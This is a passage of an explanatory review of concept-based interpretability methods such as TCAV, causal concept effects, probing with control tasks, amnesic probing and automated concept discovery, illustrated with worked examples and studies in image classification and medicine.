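| (0.8,0.1) | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| (0.2,−0.9) | 0.2 | 0.78 |

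With the CAV (1,0), four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. With the other direction, the score is 0.6. Suppose every positive sensitivity in the first column shrinks to 0.01. The average sensitivity falls from 0.28 to about −0.05, but the score remains 0.8 because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80 percent of the zebra logit, or even that they matter much.

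Kim and colleagues note that a measure could also take magnitude into account. But counting only signs prevents one photograph with an extreme gradient from dominating the result, and the score does not change if one network produces logits ten times as large as another's.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (*α-TCAV*, 2026) read scores near 1 as mostly positive influence, near 0.5 as neutral and near 0 as mostly negative. This is a reasonable guide, with two exceptions. A score of 0.5 also results when the concept strongly raises the logit for half the photographs and strongly lowers it for the rest. And because a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive, the score is 0 when the logit doesn't depend on the concept at all, just as it is when the concept always lowers the logit.

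The score is also unstable when sensitivities are close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing each yes-or-no vote with a graded one,

Φ(S(x)/τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard deviation of the photograph's sensitivity across CAVs fitted to different samples. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with zero becoming 0.5. If τ is 0.2 for all five zebras, their votes along (1,0) are 1.00, 0.69, 0.07, 1.00 and 0.84, and the average is 0.72. When the positive sensitivities shrink to 0.01 and τ stays the same, the average drops to 0.43. Under Schnoor and colleagues' assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

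Grading adds a measure of how certain the sign of each photograph's sensitivity is, but the score still doesn't measure importance. If a photograph's whole gradient halves, its sensitivity and τ both halve, so its vote doesn't change.

It does change the advice on how to use a fixed supply of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several smaller sets, which divides the variance by the number of sets. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller sets make each CAV noisier and pull the average towards 0.5. They recommend fitting one CAV to all the images and using graded votes instead of counting signs, which in their model can reproduce the expected multi-run average with about a third less variance. The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different scores, and anyone who counts signs still needs several runs.

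### Testing the score against chance

Even random images produce a CAV, and therefore a score, so Kim and colleagues test whether the score differs reliably from what a meaningless direction would give. They refit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new random set of negatives, and compute a score for each fit. A two-sided t-test compares the mean of these scores with 0.5. This is a reasonable baseline because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction flips the sign of every sensitivity.

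The test statistic is

t = (mean − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √n),

with n the number of runs. Suppose ten runs have a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then t is 0.06/0.047, or about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a deviation at least this large almost a quarter of the time, so the concept does not pass. Now suppose 500 runs have a mean of only 0.52 with the same standard deviation. The denominator shrinks to 0.0067 and t is about 3.0, which chance would produce about three times in a thousand. This concept passes, although its score is closer to neutral.

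With 500 runs and this standard deviation, any mean above roughly 0.515 is significant. As computing gets cheaper and more runs become practical, users who read "significant" as "important" will be misled more often. The mean score and the spread between runs are more informative than the p-value, but they too describe only how consistent the sign is.

Testing many concepts creates another problem, since some will pass by luck. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by two, so with the conventional threshold of 0.05, a result needs a p-value below 0.025. This is lenient for many practical uses. Someone who tests nine concepts in four layers runs 36 tests and, without correction, should expect about two false positives if none of the concepts matters.

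The test removed a result that looked wrong. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, but its CAVs failed the test. In every layer where the CAVs passed, "striped" was the most important texture.

However, the 500 runs differ only in their negatives. They all use the same concept images, so a fault in those images, such as the fabric close-ups mentioned earlier, affects every run in the same way, and the test can miss it.

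### The 2018 experiments

The published version of the TCAV paper (2018) contains three kinds of experiment. In the first, Kim and colleagues analysed two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, with concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. As common sense would suggest, "red" was important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results pointed to bias, even though nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a race concept, as other researchers had already suspected from looking at images.

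The race concept had a stronger effect on "ping-pong ball" in layers closer to the output, while texture already influenced the zebra score in earlier layers.

"Arms" is probably important to the class "dumbbell" because people often photograph dumbbells while someone is holding them. If so, the network might do worse on photographs of dumbbells lying on a rack, which one could test.

These findings are plausible, but they are limited evidence for the method. The researchers had expected each result or seen hints of it, and no independent measurement established how much the network used the concept. For instance, the apron result would look the same if the CAV for "female" had picked up a confounded property such as long hair.

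To address this, Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written at the bottom. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different amount of noise in the captions. Without noise, every cab picture had the word "cab" on it. With 30 percent noise, each picture had a 30 percent chance of having a random word such as "rabbit" instead.

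To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network should still do well on these if it had relied on the picture, but fail if it had relied on the caption. They fitted one CAV to the images of each class and another to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. They then compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy on the uncaptioned pictures.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes used the picture and sometimes the caption. As the noise increased, accuracy without captions and the score for the image concept rose together. By contrast, 50 online workers who saw saliency maps from two of the same networks did little better than chance at judging which cue mattered more.

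This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the comparison could have contradicted TCAV. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the ground truth is only approximate. Accuracy on uncaptioned pictures measures how well a network classifies them without a caption. A network might rely on the caption whenever there is one and still recognise a cab without it, and this test would count that network as using the picture. The sample is also small, with four networks and results reported for two of the three classes, and a printed word is a far more distinct concept than most that interest a doctor.

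The third experiment concerned diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. The network graded photographs of the retina from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most advanced form). Doctors base the grade on signs such as microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use and a low score to a sign with no diagnostic value.

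For level 1, the scores partly disagreed with medical practice. Microaneurysms, a sign of level 1, had a high score, but so did HMA, a type of aneurysm that is diagnostic of a higher level and more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, an error Kim and colleagues connected to the high HMA score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

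The connection is a useful lead, but the score does not fully explain the error. It shows that moving along the HMA direction raises the level 1 logit, which on its own would favour the correct grade. The network predicts level 2 when the level 2 logit is higher, so explaining the mistake would require showing that HMA raises that logit even more on the eyes the network misgraded. A more cautious reading is that the network does not separate the signs of the two levels as doctors do.

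In an appendix, Kim and colleagues also altered two sets of images to make the network classify them as zebras. One set looked like random noise and the other like ordinary photographs of something else. The network classified 100 percent of the first set and 99 percent of the second as zebras, but their TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebra images. An unusual distribution of scores could therefore signal tampering. Kim and colleagues do not claim that this check would be a sufficient defence, and an attacker who knew about it could try to imitate the normal distribution.

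### What a small step misses

Conceptual sensitivity describes the effect of an infinitesimal step from the current activations. Users often want to know instead what would happen if the concept were absent. The two effects can differ greatly when the logit levels off.

Suppose the zebra logit rises one for one with the first activation until that activation reaches 3, then stays flat. A photograph of a boldly striped zebra has a first activation of 5. A small step along (1,0) doesn't change the logit, so the sensitivity is zero and the photograph counts against the concept. Yet removing the stripes, so that the activation falls to 0, would lower the logit by 3. This error is most likely for the clearest examples of a concept. The opposite error can also occur. If the slope is steep but levels off almost immediately, the sensitivity is large even though the concept can never change the logit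 by much.

Some later methods take a larger step. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) moves the activations a finite distance along the CAV and reruns the remaining layers, without changing the network's weights. It uses softmax scores, which are the logits of all classes converted into shares that add up to 1. These scores also reflect competition between classes, which one logit alone could not show in the retinopathy example. The user has to choose how far to move the activations, and a long step can produce activations that no real photograph would.

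*TPCAV*, an adaptation for models that make predictions from DNA sequences, multiplies the CAV by attribution scores instead of the gradient. These scores divide up the difference between the prediction for an input and the prediction for a chosen baseline. The result is therefore relative to the baseline and depends on which sequence the user considers neutral.

Neither change makes the measurement equivalent to editing the input. When stripes are removed from a photograph, the early layers determine how the activations change, and the CAV is only an estimate of that change.

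### Uses in medicine since 2025

Many of the recent applications are in medicine, probably because doctors already have names for the signs they look for. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends TCAV for questions such as whether a model relies on immune cells in the tissue to grade a tumour, but judges that the method "remains largely research-focused". *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* also finds little research on concept-based explanation in medical imaging.

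In one of the more detailed applications, *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) evaluated a network they had developed to detect a weak heartbeat from an electrocardiogram (ECG). They defined a heartbeat as weak if the heart's main pumping chamber ejects 40 percent of its blood or less with each beat. In 681 patients at a South Korean hospital, the network reached an AUROC of 0.919, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with the condition had about a 92 percent chance of receiving a higher score than one without it.

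Lee and colleagues took labelled ECGs from a public dataset and built nine concepts from them, all of them signs that cardiologists associate with this kind of heart failure. They computed TCAV scores in each of the network's four blocks of layers. Six concepts scored highest in the first block:

| Concept | TCAV score in the first block |
|---|---|
| Left bundle branch block (a delayed signal to the left side of the heart) | 0.984 |
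| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.974 |
| Abnormal T wave | 0.964 |
| Abnormal Q wave | 0.926 |
| Prolonged QT interval | 0.922 |
| Left axis deviation | 0.816 |

The 95 percent confidence interval for left bundle branch block ran from 0.978 to 0.990. Lee and colleagues conclude that the network's reasoning agrees with medical knowledge and that the concepts are integral to its predictions. The scores give some support to the first conclusion, because the concepts consistently push the prediction in the direction a cardiologist would expect. They are not enough to establish the second. A score of 0.984 means that almost every sensitivity was positive, and the narrow interval means that repeated runs agreed on this, but neither number measures how much the prediction would change if the concept were absent from the patient's ECG.

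The choice of concepts also made a reassuring result likely. Lee and colleagues compared their nine concepts with random sets of recordings, which had little importance in the first and last blocks. They did not include a recognisable ECG pattern unrelated to a weak heartbeat. High scores for such a pattern would have suggested that the method responds to abnormal recordings in general.

A study of endoscopy images shows how such a reassuring result can be incomplete. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) tested a network that sorts images of the digestive tract into normal and abnormal. They fitted CAVs for "polyp" and "instrument", using 20 pairs of example sets for each. The polyp concept scored exactly 1 for abnormal images and exactly 0 for normal ones. The instrument concept was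 not significant, which seemed right because an instrument in the picture is not a sign of health or disease.

Another explanation method suggested that the network did associate instruments with normal images. Storås and colleagues therefore cut instruments out of some images and pasted them into others. Accuracy on abnormal images fell from 0.943 to 0.783, while accuracy on normal images rose slightly, from 0.949 to 0.967. The instruments evidently made the network more likely to classify an image as normal. Part of the drop could be due to pasted instruments covering polyps, but the TCAV result had given no reason to look for a problem.

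*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains how scores of exactly 0 and 1 arise in similar networks. In many image networks, only an averaging step and a weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer, so the gradient of the logit at that layer is the same for every image. All the sensitivities are then identical, and 1,000 images give no more information than one. The score must be 0 or 1, depending only on the angle between the CAV and the final weights. Storås and colleagues used this layer in a network of the same family, so their perfect scores are probably poor evidence of how consistently the network used polyps.

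This also helps explain the error about instruments. Where the remaining computation is a weighted sum, a large step has the same effect as many small ones, so the small step size cannot have caused the error. The direction itself is more likely to be wrong, and Storås and colleagues mention poor estimates from linear classifiers as a possible cause. It is therefore better not to test this layer alone, even though it is closest to the output.

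Rahman and colleagues also tested TCAV where the right answer was known. They trained 16 networks to detect one skin feature each, such as the pigment network of a mole, using pairs of images that differed strongly in that feature but hardly in six others. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, the trained feature had the highest score and differed significantly from random CAVs. It passed for 11 of the 16 networks and failed for all four transformers. Another method, which generates images with more or less of each feature, identified the trained feature in all 16 networks.

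Two further comparisons are less favourable to TCAV. When Rahman and colleagues retrained a network of the same design from a different random start, TCAV's rankings of the concepts had an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the rival method. They also trained a network on shuffled diagnoses, which could teach it nothing about melanoma. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83 percent of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers. They tested only one shuffled network and used their own variant of TCAV in a limited choice of layers, so other versions may do better. But running the same analysis on a network trained with shuffled labels is a simple precaution that would show how high the scores can get when there is no real effect to find.

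## Checking that the concept causes the prediction

When someone says that a network "uses stripes to recognise zebras", they could mean any of three things. A classifier may be able to tell striped photographs from plain ones using the network's activations. The zebra score may rise when the activations move a small step along the CAV for "striped". Or the score may fall when someone edits the stripes out of a photograph.

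Showing that stripes are readable requires a classifier that does well on held-out photographs, and better than it would with meaningless labels. Showing that the score is sensitive to stripes requires the gradient and a good reason to think that the CAV points in the right direction. Showing that stripes cause the prediction requires pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept.

A toy classifier outputs 1 if a photograph contains grass and 0 if it doesn't. Of 100 striped photographs, 90 contain grass, and of 100 plain ones, 10 do. The average output is 0.9 for the striped photographs and 0.1 for the plain ones, so the observed difference is 0.8. If an editor adds stripes to every photograph and leaves the backgrounds alone, the average output is 0.5, because half of the 200 photographs contain grass. If the editor removes all the stripes instead, the average is still 0.5, so the causal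 effect of stripes is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

TCAV can miss this. Suppose a layer has two units. One has an activation of 1 when a photograph contains grass and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for stripes. The average activations are (0.9, 1) for the striped photographs and (0.1, 0) for the plain ones. The pattern-CAV is the difference between these averages, (0.8, 1). The output equals the grass activation, so its gradient is (1, 0). Its sensitivity along the CAV, scaled to length 1, is 0.62 for every photograph. The TCAV score is therefore 1, the highest possible, even though stripes have no effect on the output. If grass were equally common in both groups, the CAV would be (0, 1) and the sensitivity would be 0.

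### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, a paper Kim co-wrote, define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E is the average over images. The expression do(C = 1) means making the concept present, whatever the image would otherwise have shown. Without the "do", the formula gives the observed difference, which was 0.8 in the grass example.

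The definition assumes that one can change a concept without changing the others. This assumption fails when concepts exclude each other. The result also depends on how the images are made, since pasting a car into a street scene is a different intervention from photographing a street with a parked car.

In the simplest experiment, each image showed one coloured bar, and a network classified it as horizontal or vertical. Goyal and colleagues made 90 percent of the horizontal bars red and 90 percent of the vertical ones green. When they recoloured the bars in the test images, the network's predictions stayed the same, so the causal effect of colour was 0. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. When they raised the imbalance to 99 percent, the network came to rely on colour, with an effect of 0.58, but the TCAV score was still 1.0. The score therefore didn't show whether the network used colour.

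Few concepts are as easy to edit cleanly as the colour of a bar. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that list, a class label and a concept label. After training, one can run the decoder twice with the same list and class label but different concept labels, which gives two images that should differ only in the concept.

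The VAE either generated both images of a pair from random numbers or encoded a real image and regenerated it with the concept switched. The second method also works for a chosen set of images, such as those the classifier gets wrong. In one example, a classifier gave a face wearing glasses a 0.88 probability of being a woman. The version without glasses got 0.40, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48 for that image.

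The table shows some results for bars and for pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into some of them. In both cases the researchers could compute the true effect by making the edit themselves.

| Images | Share with the concept in each class | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | Observed difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
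| Bars | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

TCAV's score does not estimate the size of a concept's effect, so Goyal and colleagues are slightly unfair to say that it overestimates the concept's importance. Still, a score of 0.76 for a colour that the network ignores would mislead anyone who read it as the size of the effect.

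Estimates from the generated pairs were close to the true effects. Editing real images was less accurate, and in the most unbalanced cases it found only about half of the effect. It did better on photographs of celebrities, where it estimated the effect of blonde hair on classifying faces as male or female. But the true effect was not available for those photographs, so the reference was an estimate from a second image generator used in the same way, and agreement with it is weaker evidence.

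A VAE can also learn the correlations that the method is meant to avoid. If cars and bicycles usually appear together in its training images, it may also add a car when used to add a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class has a large effect and that changing a random dummy label has almost none. On coloured digits, changing the class had an effect of 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and changing the dummy label had an effect of 0.003. They note that failing a check suggests the estimate is substantially wrong, but passing doesn't prove it right.

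### Edited and synthetic inputs

Some edits can be made without a generator. Cutting instruments out of endoscopy images and pasting them into others revealed a dependence that TCAV had missed. Concepts such as gender or pose are harder to edit. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), changing them often requires a model that represents the concept separately from everything else, or knowledge of how the concepts affect each other.

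For text, researchers usually asked people to make the edits. In CEBaB, a benchmark from 2022, annotators rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept, and researchers compared each explanation with the resulting change in the model's output. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replace the annotators with an explicit causal model. In their dataset of job applications, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. The researchers draw values for all the concepts and have GPT-4o write a personal statement from them, following a template and an invented persona. To edit the statement, they change one concept, recompute the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and persona.

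Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five language models. One of their measures is, roughly, how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes affects the output more. Guessing would score about 0.5, and the best method scored 0.74. For each text, this method finds the most similar existing text that has the changed concept, measuring similarity with a model trained on the same task. Asking a language model to edit the text scored 0.49, and erasing the concept from the activations scored 0.46 on the one dataset where they tried it.

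They included TCAV only in combination with another method, ConceptShap, and only to rank concepts across a whole dataset. In the two rankings they print, the combination found one of the three most influential concepts.

On CEBaB, editing by a language model had done better than searching for similar texts. Toker and colleagues suggest that this was because the reference there consisted of human edits, which language models are good at imitating. A method's ranking therefore depends partly on who or what produced the reference. *LIBERTy* also has limits, since its texts are synthetic. The researchers based its causal models on earlier studies and real statistics but did not intend them to match the true causal structure of the world.

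The two approaches also measure different effects. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can change their education too. A model that uses only the education section would then show an effect of gender, but it would show none if only the stated gender were edited. Testing whether a model responds to gender itself requires the narrower edit. The broader one is better for estimating how the model's decisions would differ between otherwise comparable men and women whose lives had gone differently because of their gender.

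*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts, and that free rewriting by a language model often produces irrelevant or unnatural inputs. It instead compares real examples that differ in only a few recorded features. This keeps the inputs natural, but the examples may also differ in something nobody recorded.

### Control tasks for probes

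Some concepts are hard to edit in the input. Changing a word from a noun to a verb, for example, usually changes the word itself and its meaning. Researchers then work with the activations instead. They first need to establish that the concept can be read from the activations, because the probe, the classifier fitted to them, may have learned the task on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* using a control task that has no linguistic content. They randomly assign each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels that the real task uses for parts of speech. If "ran" gets label 12, it has label 12 in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

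On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy and scored 71.2 percent on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The second probe learned the control task's meaningless labels almost as well as the parts of speech, so its selectivity is only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. This is a good reason to fit CAVs with linear classifiers, although a linear probe will miss a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

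*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. If the activations make each word easy to identify, a probe can easily look up that word's label. Part of the control accuracy then comes from the activations, so low selectivity suggests that the probe learned the task itself but doesn't prove it.

The idea needs adapting for photographs, because a classifier trained on random labels for individual photographs would always score at chance on held-out ones, which it has never seen. One could instead divide animal species into two arbitrary groups. If a classifier separated new photographs of these groups as well as it separated striped animals from plain ones, its accuracy on stripes would be little evidence that the network represents them.

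### Removing a concept from the activations

A network may not use a concept even if a classifier can read it from the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. The method fits a linear classifier for the property, deletes the direction it found, and repeats this on what remains until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, it deletes the same number of random directions.

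Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, a language model that predicts words. With the word itself visible, BERT's accuracy was about 94 percent. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered it to 62 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90 percent. Whether a word started a phrase was also easy to read from BERT's representations, with 85 percent accuracy against 59 percent for guessing. Yet removing that information left BERT's accuracy at 94 percent, and with the word hidden, accuracy fell by less than one point. Across the six properties they studied, they found almost no correlation between how readable a property was and how much removing it lowered BERT's accuracy.

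The random control shows that damage from the deletion alone doesn't explain the drop, but the deleted directions may still have contained more than the intended property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on a correlated property even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated property too.

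Suppose one activation represents a person's profession and another their gender, and a classifier predicts the profession from the sign of the profession activation alone. Two people in the same profession have activations (1, 2) and (1, −2). The correct direction for gender is (0, 1), but because profession and gender are correlated, the probe finds (0.6, 0.8). Deleting this direction turns the activations into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2), so the classifier now predicts different professions for the two people. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher might conclude that the classifier had used gender, although it began to depend on gender only after the removal.

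Deleting too little is also a problem. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer in which two units carry the same information. A probe uses one of them, and the researcher deletes it. If the later layers use that unit, the model fails even though the information is still available. If they use the other one, nothing changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need the information. Researchers can check for this with little extra work by fitting a new probe after the deletion and seeing whether it can still detect the concept.

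In small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, a new probe regained the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, had a much larger effect. It reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3 percent. But these models had to output the quantity that Jiang removed, so it isn't surprising that they needed it. A concept like stripes would be a harder test because it is only one clue to the answer.

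Replacing a concept's value may work better than removing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, gave BERT sentences with a missing verb after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". They either changed the activations to represent the subject as plural or removed the information about number. They then used separate probes to check whether the intervention had fully changed the subject's number and left the nearby noun's number alone. These two goals conflicted, and no method was reliable in every layer, but replacement was far more reliable than removal. The more reliable interventions also changed BERT's answers more.

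*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method completely changes the target property in both LLaMA-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and is more reliable overall than three earlier methods in nearly all the paper's tests. These measurements also come from probes, so their accuracy depends on the probes' accuracy. Canby and colleagues address this problem by making the two properties independent in the data for their checking probes, which is harder when a concept has dozens of correlates.

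Other methods change concepts inside a network. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and a concept bottleneck model lets a user change a predicted concept directly. Like removal, these methods show how the network responds to a change in its representation, but not whether it would respond the same way to a change in the photograph.

### Tampering with the example images

Every method that uses a CAV depends on the images that define the CAV. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) shows that someone can radically change TCAV results by making small changes to these images, without changing the network. For example, the altered images can make stripes appear unimportant for classifying zebras, or corgis appear important for classifying honeycombs.

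An auditor should therefore know where the example images came from, especially if the company under audit supplied them. Repeating the test with independently collected images is a sensible precaution. Editing the concept in ordinary test photographs would also help, because that check doesn't use the CAV.

### Spurious signals that nobody suspects

So far, the user has known which concept to test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which Kim also co-wrote, examines what happens when a network relies on something irrelevant that the user hasn't thought of. In its example, an engineer receives a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner.

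They built such networks deliberately, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For instance, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this moved more than 85 percent of the images to the class linked to the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 percent for every signal and class.

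When Adebayo and colleagues tested the signal as a concept, TCAV detected the reliance on tags and stripes but had difficulty detecting the reliance on blur. To imitate a user who doesn't suspect the signal, they then computed scores only for ordinary concepts, such as the clinical signs in an X-ray. The distributions of these scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal networks. That doesn't prove the explanations were identical, but the comparison favored TCAV, because a real user wouldn't have a normal network to compare with.

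Saliency maps often highlighted the signal even in networks that didn't rely on it. TCAV was less prone to this error.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier with one of three kinds of explanation or with its predictions alone, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for TCAV and for predictions alone:

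| Group | Explanation | Normal network | Faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | TCAV | 4 | 3 |
| No warning | None | 4 | 4 |
| Warning | TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Warning | None | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty network. With a warning, only those who saw TCAV results rejected it, while those who saw saliency maps gave it a median of 3 on a five-point scale. This is a success for TCAV, but the warned TCAV group also rated the normal network one point lower than the unwarned TCAV group did, so the gap between the two networks was one point with or without the warning. The warning may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling a faulty network from a normal one, although medians on this scale are too coarse to settle this.

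*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations of trained networks may reveal unknown spurious signals after all, and proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task. Even if an explanation changes when a network is faulty, a person still has to notice the change and work out what it means.

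## Finding concepts that no one named in advance

TCAV tests only the concepts a user thinks to specify, so it can miss a signal that nobody suspects, such as the hospital tag. Some methods therefore use an algorithm to extract candidate concepts from the network's activations, and people then try to recognise them.

### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, a paper Kim co-wrote, introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which explains one class at a time. They applied it to Inception V3 as follows:

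1. Take 50 photographs of a class, such as police vans.
2. Cut each photograph into segments three times over, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The large pieces tend to show objects and the small ones textures and colours.
3. Resize each segment to the input size the network expects, padding with grey, and record its activations in a late layer.
4. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre.
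5. Discard outliers. Keep only the 40 segments nearest each centre, and drop clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs.
6. Treat each remaining cluster as the example set for one concept and compute its TCAV score.

The fifth step removes segments such as a patch of grass that appears beside a single van. It also removes many others, because it keeps at most 1,000 of a class's 7,250 segments.

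Some of the concepts were ones a user might not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. When they removed the five most important concepts from images the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80 percent of those images.

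Thirty people also tested the clusters. In one test, they looked for the odd one out among six images, and succeeded 99 percent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 percent with hand-labelled concepts. In another, they compared four segments of one concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6 percent of the time. They seemed to agree less on what the segments had in common. When asked to describe the concept in one word, only about 56 percent used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

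ACE sometimes splits what looks like one concept into several. It returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network distinguishes them. ACE also finds only concepts that appear as a patch of pixels.

### How much of the model the concepts recover

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a completeness score for a whole set of concepts:

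completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90 percent, chance accuracy is 10 percent, and accuracy using the concepts alone is 74 percent. The completeness is then (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.64/0.80 = 0.8.

Yeh and colleagues measure how accurately the model can predict from the concepts alone. They score how closely each part of an input matches each concept vector and set low scores to zero. They then train a small network to rebuild the activations from these scores alone, and the model's own later layers make the prediction from the rebuilt activations.

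How much a concept adds to completeness can depend on which other concepts are included. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of three concepts are present, and each is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows two of the three can only guess the output, so any two have a completeness of 0, while all three together have a completeness of 1. TCAV would give each concept a neutral score of 0.5, even though the output depends on all three, because adding any one concept raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the rest. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each concept adds to every possible subset of the others, which gives each concept in this example one third.

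They also search for concepts by maximising completeness directly. They tested this on synthetic images in which 15 shapes could appear but only five affected the labels. People looked at the examples closest to each discovered concept and identified all five shapes with this method and three with ACE. The test probably favoured the new method, because a third of the labels depended on odd-or-even combinations and ACE chose its concepts by TCAV score.

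Completeness measures only how much information the concept scores carry, so concepts can be highly complete and still hard to understand. Suppose two scores, s for stripes and g for grass, are enough to recover the model's accuracy. The scores s + g and s − g would be just as complete, because s and g can be calculated from them (leaving aside the step that sets low values to zero). But hardly anyone has a concept of "stripes minus grass". In the extreme case, treating every unit in the layer as a concept would keep practically all the information without explaining anything.

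Yeh and colleagues therefore add a second objective, which rewards concepts that closely match their nearest examples and differ from one another. They suggest that if a set is very complete but still makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. The algorithm may equally have chosen directions that are hard to interpret in a space that also contains familiar ones.

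The score also compares accuracy on the true labels, so predictions made from the concepts could be as accurate as the model's own but wrong on different images.

### Splitting activations into parts that add up

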